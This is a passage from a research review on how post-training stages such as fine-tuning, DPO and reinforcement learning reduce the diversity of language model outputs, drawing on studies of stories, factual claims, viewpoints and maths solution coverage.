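In hide and seek, the full Tulu recipe made the model more predictable than the base model. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for a little over half of the increase, and preference training with DPO accounted for most of the rest.

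West and Potts held four poetry contests between the base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tulu model. Each contest had 15 four-line poems on one topic, five from each model, and people compared them in pairs. The base model wrote the most original poem in all four contests and the most pleasant poem in none. When people simply chose the poem they preferred, it won one contest. Preference correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but not with originality (−0.08), which fits the idea that annotators' liking for familiar text contributes to the narrowing. But four contests are very few, and the base model would win all four for originality about once in 81 tries even if the models were equally original.

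In a related comparison, the Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* used ten open models to simulate groups of people. It varied the prompt or the temperature to create different "individuals", then asked them to associate words with colours and to judge how similar two concepts are. The groups were less diverse when the models had gone through preference training.

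### The same stories from different models

Most recent studies test finished chat models without the matching base models. They can show that the outputs are alike, but not that preference training is the cause, because supervised fine-tuning or pretraining on overlapping web text could also be responsible. Comparing a chat model with human writers doesn't solve this problem, since the two differ in far more than preference training.

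Models' answers can be strikingly similar. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories by running five short prompts, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each on GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of just 11 words, all names, jobs or places. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2%, a keeper in 48.1% and a character called Elias in 26.5%.

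The 88.3% figure is high partly because Hamilton and Mimno picked the 11 words for being common in these same stories. But the individual words are also far more common in the generated stories than in human writing. "Elias" occurred about 2,400 times per million words in the generated stories and fewer than three times per million in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. Amateur stories from Reddit had similar rates to the novels.

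Hamilton and Mimno then looked for the source of these words in the public training data of Olmo 3. The words were rare in the pretraining data. Among the 78,958 stories used after pretraining, fewer than 4% contained any of the 11 words. The share rose from 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement-learning data. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that training may steer models towards the safest stories, since many of the other stories contain adult content or copyrighted characters, but they did not test this.

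These counts don't show which stage produced the lighthouse stories. DPO trains a model on the contrast between a preferred response and a rejected one, but Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred responses. If lighthouses were just as common in the rejected responses, DPO would have done little to make them more likely. Reinforcement learning can also make a word common even if it wasn't common in the training data, because the model learns from its own outputs. Sampling stories from each successive version of Olmo 3 would be a more direct test.

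Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared whole plots instead of words. They collected stories written by people and by ten models for 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum. A human or automatic annotator then read one reference story and decided which of two others had the more similar plot. When one of the two came from the same source as the reference, the annotator would choose it half the time if the source made no difference.

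In 53,240 such comparisons annotated automatically, the rate was between 63% and about 90% for every model but 30.8% for people, so a human story was usually closer to a model's story than to another human's. Human annotators also chose the model's story 73% of the time in such cases, but they judged only 11 of them.

This doesn't mean the models write like any particular person. Suppose human stories are scattered around an average and a model always writes something close to that average. The squared distance from a human story to the model's is then, on average, about half the squared distance between two human stories. Thennal D K and Hatzel similarly conclude that the largest models converge on a generic "mean" narrative.

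The rates also depend on which other models are in the comparison, so a low rate for people partly reflects those models. With a language model as judge, the same human stories had a rate of 6.8% against the frontier models, 21.6% against mid-sized open models and 50.0% against small Olmo models, whose stories resembled human ones less.

Thennal D K and Hatzel's temperature test comes closer to isolating the effect of preference training, because it compared versions of one 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model taken after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 reduced the rate for the supervised version from 99.2% to 76.9%, but had little effect on the other two. They did not try temperatures above 1, and they left out the base model because it didn't write coherent stories or keep to the word limit. Stage-by-stage studies of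 Olmo 3 and measures that adjust for quality address both problems more fully.

### How general is the sameness?

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, made the broadest claim, that individual models repeat themselves and that models from different developers give similar answers. In its main example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the responses reportedly fell into two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver.

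Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute this example. They labelled responses from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. A river appeared in 90.2% of the responses and weaving in only 3.3%, so one idea dominated and the others were rare. This correction makes the models look more repetitive on this prompt. But when Schaeffer and colleagues tried 12 topics with newer models, responses about time were among the least varied, so the example exaggerates how repetitive models are in general.

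They also reject the conclusion that only changes to training can solve the problem. That conclusion was based on the finding that min-p sampling had barely reduced the similarity, which is weak evidence about other methods that don't change the weights. In their own tests, changing the prompt reliably increased embedding diversity.

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) compared models with human writers, which *Artificial Hivemind* did not do. They found that 20 leading models gave significantly less varied answers than people did, and that larger models were often less varied than smaller ones from the same family. The prompts include a request to roll an imaginary 20-sided die. According to *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), the benchmark sorts a model's responses into groups of equivalent answers and counts the groups. It scores quality separately, based on a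 hypothetical user who reads one response at a time and asks for another with a fixed probability.

Short prompts may also exaggerate how much models repeat themselves. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) gave a model invented author biographies, based on 233 real authors, before asking it to write. This lowered the average cosine similarity between texts by more than 0.1. The generated texts were on average more varied within a genre than human ones, but didn't cover the same range. The extra variety also came from changing the prompt, so a model could still give nearly the same answer whenever the prompt stays the same.

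### Newer systems give a wider range of facts

The most encouraging results concern factual claims. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 systems about 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, the Falklands War and K-pop, using 200 differently worded prompts for each topic. Another language model split the 1.7 million responses into about 70 million claims, and a program grouped claims with the same meaning. They then calculated the effective number of distinct claims for each system and topic.

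A fixed number of claims can cover most of a repetitive system's range but only a fraction of a varied one's. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated how much of the system's full range each sample covered, and cut the samples down to equal coverage before comparing them.

Newer systems generally gave more varied claims than older ones in the Llama, Gemma and OpenAI families, but not in the Qwen family. Gemma 3 and GPT-5 made the largest gains over their predecessors. Larger models were less varied than smaller ones, as in NoveltyBench. Giving a system relevant web pages raised the average effective number from about 940 to 1,600.

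Every system still gave less varied claims than the top 40 Google results. The most varied, GPT-5, had an effective number of 2,621, about 16% below the 3,110 for search. The true gap may be larger, because the search sample was less complete than the others. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), a press release about the study, puts GPT-5 at least 18.7% below Google, but 18.7% is how far search was above GPT-5.

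The upward trend may be compatible with the finding by Qiu and colleagues that newer models mostly give more similar answers, because Qiu and colleagues repeated the same prompt, while Wright and colleagues pooled the responses to 200 different prompts. A newer model could respond more to differences in wording and still repeat itself when the wording stays the same. Wright and colleagues also did not check whether the claims were true, so some of the variety may consist of errors. The trend comes from finished models, with no matching base models for comparison, so it doesn't show that preference training now reduces variety less. Better pretraining data could also explain the trend.

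### When a narrow default is useful

Some narrowing is deliberate. If a model estimates that a statement is 80% likely to be true, most users would rather read "probably" every time than "yes" 80% of the time and "no" the rest. Developers also want harmful replies to be rare no matter how often someone asks. West and Potts point out that losing the ability to play unpredictably may be good for safety, because unpredictability matters most in competitive and possibly deceptive settings.

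The same pressure can remove reasonable views on contested questions. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer one of two answers. A standard reward model then scores that answer about 0.2 higher than the other, since log(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20. With a KL weight of 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, the optimal RLHF policy multiplies the odds of the majority's answer by e^(0.20/0.05), or about 55. If the two answers were equally likely before training, the minority's answer would then appear less than 2% of the time.

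A narrow default does little harm if users can still get the other view by asking for it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether users can. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, where each option reflects one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six differences, they trained one copy of a model towards one side and another copy towards the other. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and also tried DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

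With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including questions on topics left out of training. As training continued, they also became worse at following explicit instructions to answer from the other side, which they had done well at the start. DPO and RLHF had the same two effects, and weaker KL penalties made the decline in this ability worse. When the models answered in their own words, their ability to argue for the other side lasted longer but eventually declined too.

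These experiments isolate the effect of training better than comparisons of finished models do, but in most runs every training example favoured the same side, whereas developers of commercial models mix many goals and kinds of data. The results show that preference training can remove a model's ability to express a view on request, but they do not show how often this happens in practice. Since supervised fine-tuning had the same effect, the cause seems to be the one-sided data more than any particular algorithm.

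Dierking and colleagues also tested whether the models could still identify which answer matched the view they were asked to take. In most failures they could not, so refusal to follow the instruction explains only a small share. Further training only on matching answers to views restored much of the lost ability and left the default mostly unchanged. A developer may therefore be able to keep a predictable default without losing the alternatives.

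## Which training stage removes variety, and how much of the loss is only errors?

The developers of Olmo 3 released versions from before and after each stage of training, which makes it possible to see where variety was lost. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 of these versions, each with 7 billion parameters. One was the base model, and the other 12 descend from it by three routes:

- The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. They went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 2.3 million examples written by two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then DPO, then RLVR.
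- The Instruct models answer directly. They went through the same three stages, but their SFT data came from more sources, including several GPT models.
- The six RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6, on 15 tasks that included maths, code, summaries, stories and questions about contested values. The table shows how much embedding distance, their main measure of variety, changed at each stage. Figures are percentages of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks.

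| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93 |

### Is reinforcement learning the main cause?

Both the Think and Instruct models had lost over 60% of the base model's variety before RLVR began, and RLVR then changed variety by only about 5%. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety. These results complicate the common view that reinforcement learning is the stage that removes variety. Kirk and colleagues did find a large loss from RLHF on summaries, but they used a different reward and had no DPO stage before RLHF.

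The training data seem to matter as much as the method, because SFT lowered variety with one dataset and raised it with another. SFT for the Think model cut variety to 38% of the base level. SFT for the Instruct models then started from that Think model rather than the base model, and raised variety to 62%.

Karouzos and colleagues credit the wider range of sources and advise developers who want variety not to rely on one or two teacher models. Their explanation is plausible, but the second dataset also left out the reasoning traces and added examples of using software tools, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of teachers. DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning, which may also have contributed indirectly to the narrowness of the Think data.

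The RL-Zero result is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of those models barely improved. The version trained on maths went from 52% to 61% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and from 48% to 49% on a set of harder algebra problems. The final Think model scored 93% and 77% on the same two sets. Training that has so little effect on a model's accuracy might also have little effect on its variety.

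After longer training on code, one RL-Zero model's success rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from 1.6% to 66.5%. The embedding distance between its correct programs was 42% lower than between the base model's, but their structure was almost as varied. The base model solved so few of these problems that neither comparison is very reliable.

Reinforcement learning also causes large losses of variety on some tasks that averages over 15 tasks don't show. On GSM8K, the Instruct model's embedding distance was 0.105 after SFT, 0.141 after DPO and 0.078 after RLVR. The drop during RLVR was equal to 37% of the base model's variety, or nearly half of what remained after DPO.

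The study also provides little evidence about variety in reasoning paths. Karouzos and colleagues removed the Think models' reasoning traces before comparing responses, so two responses that reached an answer by different methods could look the same. The researchers measured variety in final answers, not whether RLVR lowers pass@k.

An earlier model in the same family shows a steadier decline. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, sampled ten responses to each of 300 prompts from the base, SFT, DPO and RLVR versions of OLMo 2 7B. They fed the responses one after another into a separate base model and measured how hard the last one was to predict from the earlier ones. They multiplied this by a measure of how plausible the responses were on their own, so that random text wouldn't count as varied. The score fell at every stage, including RLVR. Some of that fall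 could reflect more predictable writing in general, because a response that is easy to predict by itself also lowers the score.

### Does the reasoning trace cause the narrowing?

The Think models might give similar answers because writing out their reasoning leads them to the same conclusion each time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues put an empty reasoning section at the start of each reply, which made the models answer directly. The table shows embedding distance on five of the tasks.

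| Task | Base model | Think | Think, reasoning suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 0.172 | 0.051 | 0.052 |
| PRISM (contested values) | 0.408 | 0.091 | 0.102 |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | 0.540 | 0.199 | 0.245 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |

On maths, accuracy fell from 93% to 75% and variety stayed the same. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights and not in the format of its replies. They also state that variety recovered on no task, but by their own scores most of the lost variety came back on TL;DR summaries.

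The recovered variety may not be worth much. A language model judge preferred the Think model's TL;DR summaries to the reference summaries 38% of the time with the reasoning and 12.5% without it, so some of the extra variety probably consists of bad summaries.

The paper also concludes more broadly that changes at sampling time alone can't fix the collapse, but this experiment is too narrow to show that. The models had not learned to answer with an empty reasoning section, and suppressing the reasoning is only one of many changes a user could try.

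### Errors removed and alternatives lost

Embedding distance, like entropy, counts variety among wrong answers as well as right ones, so it usually falls when a model makes fewer mistakes. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) recommends checking the basic quality of text in general before measuring its variety in meaning, because noisy or irrelevant text can also score highly.

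Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects on six tasks where a program can check the answers. They measured the average distance between all responses to a prompt, D_all, and the average distance between the correct ones, D_correct. The share of the loss that is narrowing among correct answers is then

(fall in D_correct) / (fall in D_all)

In the toy policy, if the distance between two different responses is 1, D_all is 0.60 and D_correct is 0.37. Training that removes only W, the wrong response, lowers D_all to 0.37 and leaves D_correct unchanged, so the share is zero. Training that leaves only A lowers both to zero, so the share is 0.37/0.60, or 62%.

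The next table shows the results of the calculation for the final Instruct model. IFEval tests whether responses follow checkable instructions, such as formatting requirements, and MBPP is a set of short programming problems.

| Task | D_all, base → Instruct | D_correct, base → Instruct | Share due to narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
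| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

For the final Think model, the same calculation gives the share of the loss due to narrowing among correct answers as 95% on IFEval and 65% on MBPP. Karouzos and colleagues state lower shares in their text, 83.4% for IFEval and 38% for MBPP. By their stated figure, most of the loss on MBPP is the removal of errors, but the distances they list imply that most of it is narrowing among correct programs.

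On MBPP, correct programs from the Instruct and Think models also varied less in structure than those from the base model. Karouzos and colleagues compared the programs' syntax trees, which represent how the code is put together. The average distance between trees was 0.93 for the base model, 0.69 for Instruct and 0.59 for Think.

The shares are still rough because D_correct includes only prompts with at least two correct responses, so a weak base model and a strong trained one are compared on different sets of problems. This matters most for HumanEval, where the base model solved only 14% of the problems even with 16 attempts.

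The ratio also doesn't split the loss into two parts, because it can exceed 100%. If the toy policy moved all the probability of B and C to A but kept W at 0.48, D_correct would fall by 0.37 and D_all by only 0.10, a ratio of 370%. Because of the remaining errors, D_all would not reflect most of the narrowing among correct answers.

Karouzos and colleagues also argue that similar correct answers limit the benefit of majority voting. On GSM8K, a vote among 16 responses raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, and Think's by only 0.4 points. But correct solutions to a maths problem all count as votes for the same number, whatever their methods. Think gained little mainly because it was already right 93% of the time, which left few errors for voting to correct.

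### Counting different outputs that are good enough

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) measure variety only among outputs that meet a quality standard, because someone who wants ten usable ideas may not care how similar a model's outputs are on average.

They wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks. Each one describes an input, such as a list of number pairs, and asks for a function that processes it, but doesn't say what the function should compute. A program is valid if it runs on every test input and returns something. Two programs are different if their outputs differ on any test input. The score for each task is the number of different valid programs divided by the number of samples, which was 32.

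Suppose one model writes 8 valid programs, all distinct, and another writes 24 valid programs, only 12 of them distinct. The second model scores higher, 0.375 against 0.25, even though half of its valid programs are repeats.

Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in models built on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Every kind of post-trained model scored higher than the base models. Reinforcement-learned models also scored higher than SFT models, by about 2.5 standard deviations, while DPO's advantage over SFT could easily be due to chance. But among valid programs alone, the reinforcement-learned models repeated themselves more than the SFT models, by about 3.1 standard deviations.

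This second result agrees with the narrowing that Karouzos and colleagues found on MBPP. Post-training can make correct programs more alike and still give a user more distinct ones in 32 attempts, because many more attempts work. The advantage may not last far beyond 32 attempts. A model that draws on a small set of programs eventually runs out of new ones, and a less accurate model with a wider range could then produce more distinct correct programs.

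The evidence from story writing is less convincing. For each pair of stories, a language model rated the quality of both and how similar they were, and the score was

quality of the first × quality of the second × (1 − similarity)

Shypula and colleagues report a large advantage for reinforcement learning over SFT on this score too, but their results for individual models don't fit that finding well. The table shows one example, with all scores out of 100.

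| Llama 3.1 8B | Quality | Variety, ignoring quality | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.2 | 69.7 | 9.9 |
| Tulu 3, SFT | 58.6 | 60.2 | 19.8 |
| Tulu 3, DPO | 88.8 | 30.7 | 18.1 |
| Tulu 3, reinforcement learning | 90.7 | 24.8 | 19.0 |

Between the SFT model and the final model, quality rose by about half and variety fell by more than half, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. The base model is clearly the worst, but whether the SFT model or the final model is better depends on how much weight is given to quality relative to variety. A user who can quickly discard bad stories might reasonably prefer the SFT model.

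### Several views in one answer

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that most of the apparent loss of variety isn't a loss of useful information. They think training removes unhelpful answers and combines the views from several base-model answers into one longer answer. They call variety across repeated answers distributional pluralism, and variety within a single answer Overton pluralism.

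One study compared the base version of Llama 2 7B with Llama 2 Chat, drawing five answers to each question. On 434 yes-or-no questions about controversial topics, the base model's answers averaged 37 words and the chat model's 412. The average overlap in vocabulary between answers was 0.17 for the base model and 0.36 for the chat model. GPT-4 then classified each answer as yes, no, both or other. The base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model gave both sides far more often and was more consistent from one answer to the next.

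On a separate set of 50 open-ended questions, GPT-4 rated how helpful each base-model answer was and how much of its content also appeared in the chat model's answer. The base-model answers with the least overlap tended to be unhelpful. This supports the claim that little of value was lost, though GPT-4 also went through preference training and may underrate answers that don't sound like a chat assistant's. Lake and colleagues caution that they tested only models of up to 7 billion parameters and questions in English.

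Another of their results suggests that answers can improve without becoming much more similar. They prompted the base model with instructions and three example questions with good answers. On the controversial questions, its helpfulness rose from 2.2 to 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.8 for the chat model, but the overlap between its answers rose only from 0.17 to 0.23. These answers were about half as long as the chat model's, so each may have covered fewer views.

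Karouzos and colleagues looked at similar questions in PRISM, and their results are compatible with Lake and colleagues' account. The Think model's embedding distance fell by 78%, but a measure of how often its answers contradict each other fell only from 1.09 to 1.04. A value above 1 means the answers contradict each other more often than they agree. The Think model's answers may still take different sides in similar language, or they may just be incoherent. For the Instruct model the measure fell to 0.95, so its answers agreed slightly more often than they conflicted.

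The argument is weaker for other tasks. A long answer can give both sides of a controversy, but a response to a programming problem usually contains one program, and a response to a story prompt contains one story. The correct programs that disappeared on MBPP are therefore unlikely to appear in longer answers. Even on controversial questions, an answer that covers both sides mainly helps someone who asks once, and asking again adds little if the model repeats the same summary.

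## Do models trained on checkable problems lose ways of solving them?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a wide range of open models could still solve as many problems after RLVR if given hundreds of attempts. The RLVR models were right more often on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the base models solved more problems. They concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, but doesn't teach it new ones. The stage-by-stage studies of Olmo 3 compared final answers and didn't test what models could solve with hundreds of attempts.

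Their maths tests used the base versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and of Llama 3.1 8B, along with RLVR versions that other groups had released. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K to AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students. They also tested models on programming and on problems with images, but the starting models for those tests had already been instruction-tuned. They sampled up to 1,024 attempts per problem at a temperature of 0.6.

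The base models usually overtook the RLVR models after tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On Minerva, a set of university-level maths and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts per problem. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its RLVR version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of LiveCodeBench programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RLVR version solved 20, including one the starting model missed.

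The base model doesn't always overtake the trained models as more answers are sampled. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six reinforcement-learning algorithms on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH. At pass@256, all six trained models scored slightly above the base model on MATH500, and three did on new Omni-MATH problems. The loss became clearer with further GRPO training.

| | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
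|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the accuracy gain came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss came afterwards. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps are about 29 passes through the same 2,000 problems, so the result may be due as much to repetition as to reinforcement learning.

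When Yue and colleagues raised the RLVR model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model at large k, so flattening the next-token probabilities doesn't recover the lost problems. They also added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, which left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. In theory the penalty should have the opposite effect, but Kirk and colleagues found something similar with summaries.

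The claim that RLVR's reasoning paths already exist in the base model rests partly on perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to a text's tokens on average. The base model's perplexity was no higher on the RLVR model's responses than on its own. But this test used only two AIME problems, and a small difference in perplexity can mean a large difference in the probability of a whole response. A 1,000-token response with a perplexity of 1.2 is about e^80 times more likely than one of the same length with a perplexity of 1.3.

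### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model can get the right answer by luck, and more attempts make this more likely. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of producing the right answer to a given problem within 1,024 attempts.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that lucky answers explain much of the base models' lead. They propose CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt only if the answer is correct and so is the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that the model writes out before answering. If a base model got the right answer to a problem 2% of the time but reasoned correctly only 0.1% of the time, its pass@256 would be 0.99 and its CoT-pass@256 would be 0.23.

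One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RLVR model built on it. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each solution several times, and the study tried accepting a solution if any, most or all of those judgments were favourable. By ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as usual. By CoT-pass@k, the RLVR model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which was released after the base model's training data was collected. RLVR made less difference on MATH-500 and AMC23, and none on Minerva.

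Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some of the solutions. On the hardest GSM8K problems that each model could solve, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the RLVR model's 25. On the hardest AIME 2024 problems, they found one for 5 of the base model's 6 and 4 of the RLVR model's 6. These checks used smaller models than Wen and colleagues did, and very few AIME problems.

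The automatic judge has weaknesses too. Wen and colleagues require reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so a base model that skips steps can fail even when its method is sound. Some of the gap may therefore exist because the RLVR model writes out its work more fully. Their reply also covers only maths, but Yue and colleagues saw the same crossover in programming, where passing every test by luck is very unlikely.

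Wen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect better reasoning from a reward that checks only answers. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning reaches the right answer, β the same chance for unsound reasoning, and c the current share of sound reasoning. The average reward is cα + (1 − c)β. The average amount by which a response beats it is

sound reasoning: (1 − c)(α − β)

unsound reasoning: −c(α − β)

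Suppose 20% of a model's sampled answers use sound reasoning, which reaches the correct final answer 90% of the time, while flawed reasoning reaches it 10% of the time. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.26. Answers with sound reasoning then earn 0.64 more than this on average, and answers with flawed reasoning earn 0.16 less. GRPO trains on these differences, divided by the spread of the rewards, so it favours sound reasoning even though the checker never reads the reasoning. This holds only if sound reasoning reaches the correct answer more often than flawed reasoning does, which may not be true on problems where a flawed shortcut happens to work.

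In their own training run, the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps. But on the easier training questions, a substantial fraction of responses still contained flawed reasoning after 180 steps, when nearly all the answers were right.

None of this shows that RLVR preserves several methods of solving a problem, because CoT-pass@k, like pass@k, stays the same if a model drops all but one of its sound methods and uses that one as often as it used all of them combined.

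### Longer training and larger models

*ProRL* (2025) tried to expand what a model can solve by training it for much longer. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team found new reasoning patterns after training but also acknowledged some loss of pass@k. The team suspected that earlier experiments had used only one domain, such as maths, and had stopped before real exploration could begin. ProRL's results may be compatible with the GRPO table above, because training for more steps on varied problems differs from making more passes through 2,000 similar ones.

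Wen and colleagues describe another 2025 model, AceReason-Nemotron, that improved on its starting model at every k up to 1,024. The AceReason team reported that their model solved four AIME 2024 problems that the starting model had missed in 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues reply on their project page that the starting model solves three of them within 1,024 attempts and the fourth after 5,120.

Whether such a solution counts as new depends on how rare it must be in the base model's answers to qualify. A method that appears once in 5,000 attempts is technically present, but few users would ever see it. Yue and colleagues reply that reinforcement learning might find a solution with a chance of 1 in 10,000 or 100,000, but is extremely unlikely to find one with a chance of 1 in 10 billion. On the same page they say they don't claim that reinforcement learning can never go beyond the base model,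 which is more cautious than the paper's statement that RLVR models remain "bounded by" their base models.

Most of the detailed evidence, including the experiments below, comes from open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. In their NeurIPS slides, Yue and colleagues extended their tests to 72 billion parameters and to Magistral-medium, which they called near-frontier in 2025, and reported the same pattern. They limited their conclusion to current RLVR in the open-source community. These results don't establish a limit on what frontier systems can solve. In autumn 2026, frontier systems solved long-open mathematical problems, including the Unique Games Conjecture, as Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026).

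### A puzzle with a complete list of solutions

Countdown allows a more direct test, because a program can list every solution. Zhou and Li trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown with PPO, an older algorithm that GRPO derives from, and tested it on 150 new puzzles, with 320 attempts at each. They also tested saved versions of a model that someone else had trained from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO.

| | pass@1 | pass@256 | Solution coverage, 320 attempts |
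|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, base model | 0.001 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
| PPO, step 25 | 0.005 | 0.416 | 0.189 |
| PPO, step 50 | 0.051 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| PPO, step 75 | 0.129 | 0.543 | 0.283 |
| PPO, step 150 | 0.323 | 0.457 | 0.152 |
| PPO, step 275 | 0.285 | 0.385 | 0.111 |
| GRPO, step 25 | 0.121 | 0.750 | 0.467 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 0.429 | 0.621 | 0.268 |

In the PPO run, coverage more than tripled by step 50, then fell by two thirds from that peak. The final model covers about as many solutions as the base model did, and its pass@256 is higher. But fewer than 3% of the base model's responses had a valid format, so its scores are weak evidence of how many solutions it could have found. Early training mostly taught the model to answer in a form that the checker accepts.

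Zhou and Li write that pass@1 rose more than fiftyfold between steps 50 and 275, but their table shows a rise from 0.051 to 0.285, or about 5.6-fold.

The clearest evidence of lost solutions comes from the 58 puzzles that the model solved at both step 50 and step 275. On these puzzles, pass@1 rose from 0.117 to 0.737 while coverage fell from 0.564 to 0.286. More correct attempts would normally reveal more solutions, so the model must have been repeating the same solutions much more often. Of the individual solutions it found at step 50 across all puzzles, only 31% turned up again at step 275.

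The fall in pass@256 is harder to interpret. It comes from 33 puzzles that the model solved at step 50 but not at step 275, and the model solved no new ones. On those 33, the final model never gave an answer in a valid format in 320 attempts per puzzle, and it still solved none of them with up to 2,048 attempts. It may have lost the solutions, or some attempts may have reached the token limit before finishing, since the test allowed 256 tokens per response and training had allowed 1,024.

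### Openings the model no longer tries

A model can lose a solution because it never starts on it or because it starts and then makes a mistake. Zhou and Li call these failures of access and of execution. They group solutions by opening, meaning the first number and the first operation. In the earlier puzzle with 4, 5, 7, 9 and a target of 24, "4 ×" is an opening that leads to at least two solutions. For an opening b,

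P(solve through b) = P(start with b) × P(finish correctly, given b)

To see which factor changed, they took 1,530 valid solutions from the solver and measured how likely the PPO model was to write each one at steps 25 and 275. The probability of each token fell on average by a factor of about 90 in the opening and about 1.3 after it. On a log scale, the drop per token was 16 times larger in the opening than in the rest of the solution. In the GRPO run, it was 11 times larger.

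The per-token ratio overstates the contrast, because an opening is about two tokens long. Over whole solutions, the opening still accounts for about three quarters of the total drop in log-probability, so models lose alternatives mainly there.

They then began the model's reply with words such as "Let me try: 4 *" and counted how often it reached a valid solution with that opening. At step 275, the rate was 1.8% without the supplied opening and 21.2% with it. Random arithmetic after the same opening would succeed about 7% of the time, so the model was using some skill. At step 50, the rate with a supplied opening was only 11.3%, so training had made the model better at finishing these solutions even though it had become less likely to start them.

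This fits the gradient calculation described earlier: an opening that the model seldom tries gets little reinforcement, even if it would usually work.

The model succeeds more often from an abandoned opening if that opening was once familiar. When given one of 28 openings that it had used at step 50 but never used in 320 attempts at step 275, the model succeeded 52.9% of the time. On a wider set of 276 openings that it never used, it succeeded 8.7% of the time. Many of the rarer solutions were therefore hard for the model to finish even when it was given the opening.

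In the GRPO run, supplying an opening raised success through that opening from 10.4% to 18.8%. But forcing the model away from its usual route lowered the chance of finding any valid solution from 43.4% to 35.4%.

### Fewer ways to start ordinary maths problems

Ordinary maths problems have no complete list of solutions, so Zhou and Li measured the entropy of the first calculation in a response. The table gives averages over six benchmarks.

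| | pass@1 | pass@64 | Entropy of first calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 0.379 | 0.754 | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, RLVR | 0.510 | 0.760 | 0.74 |
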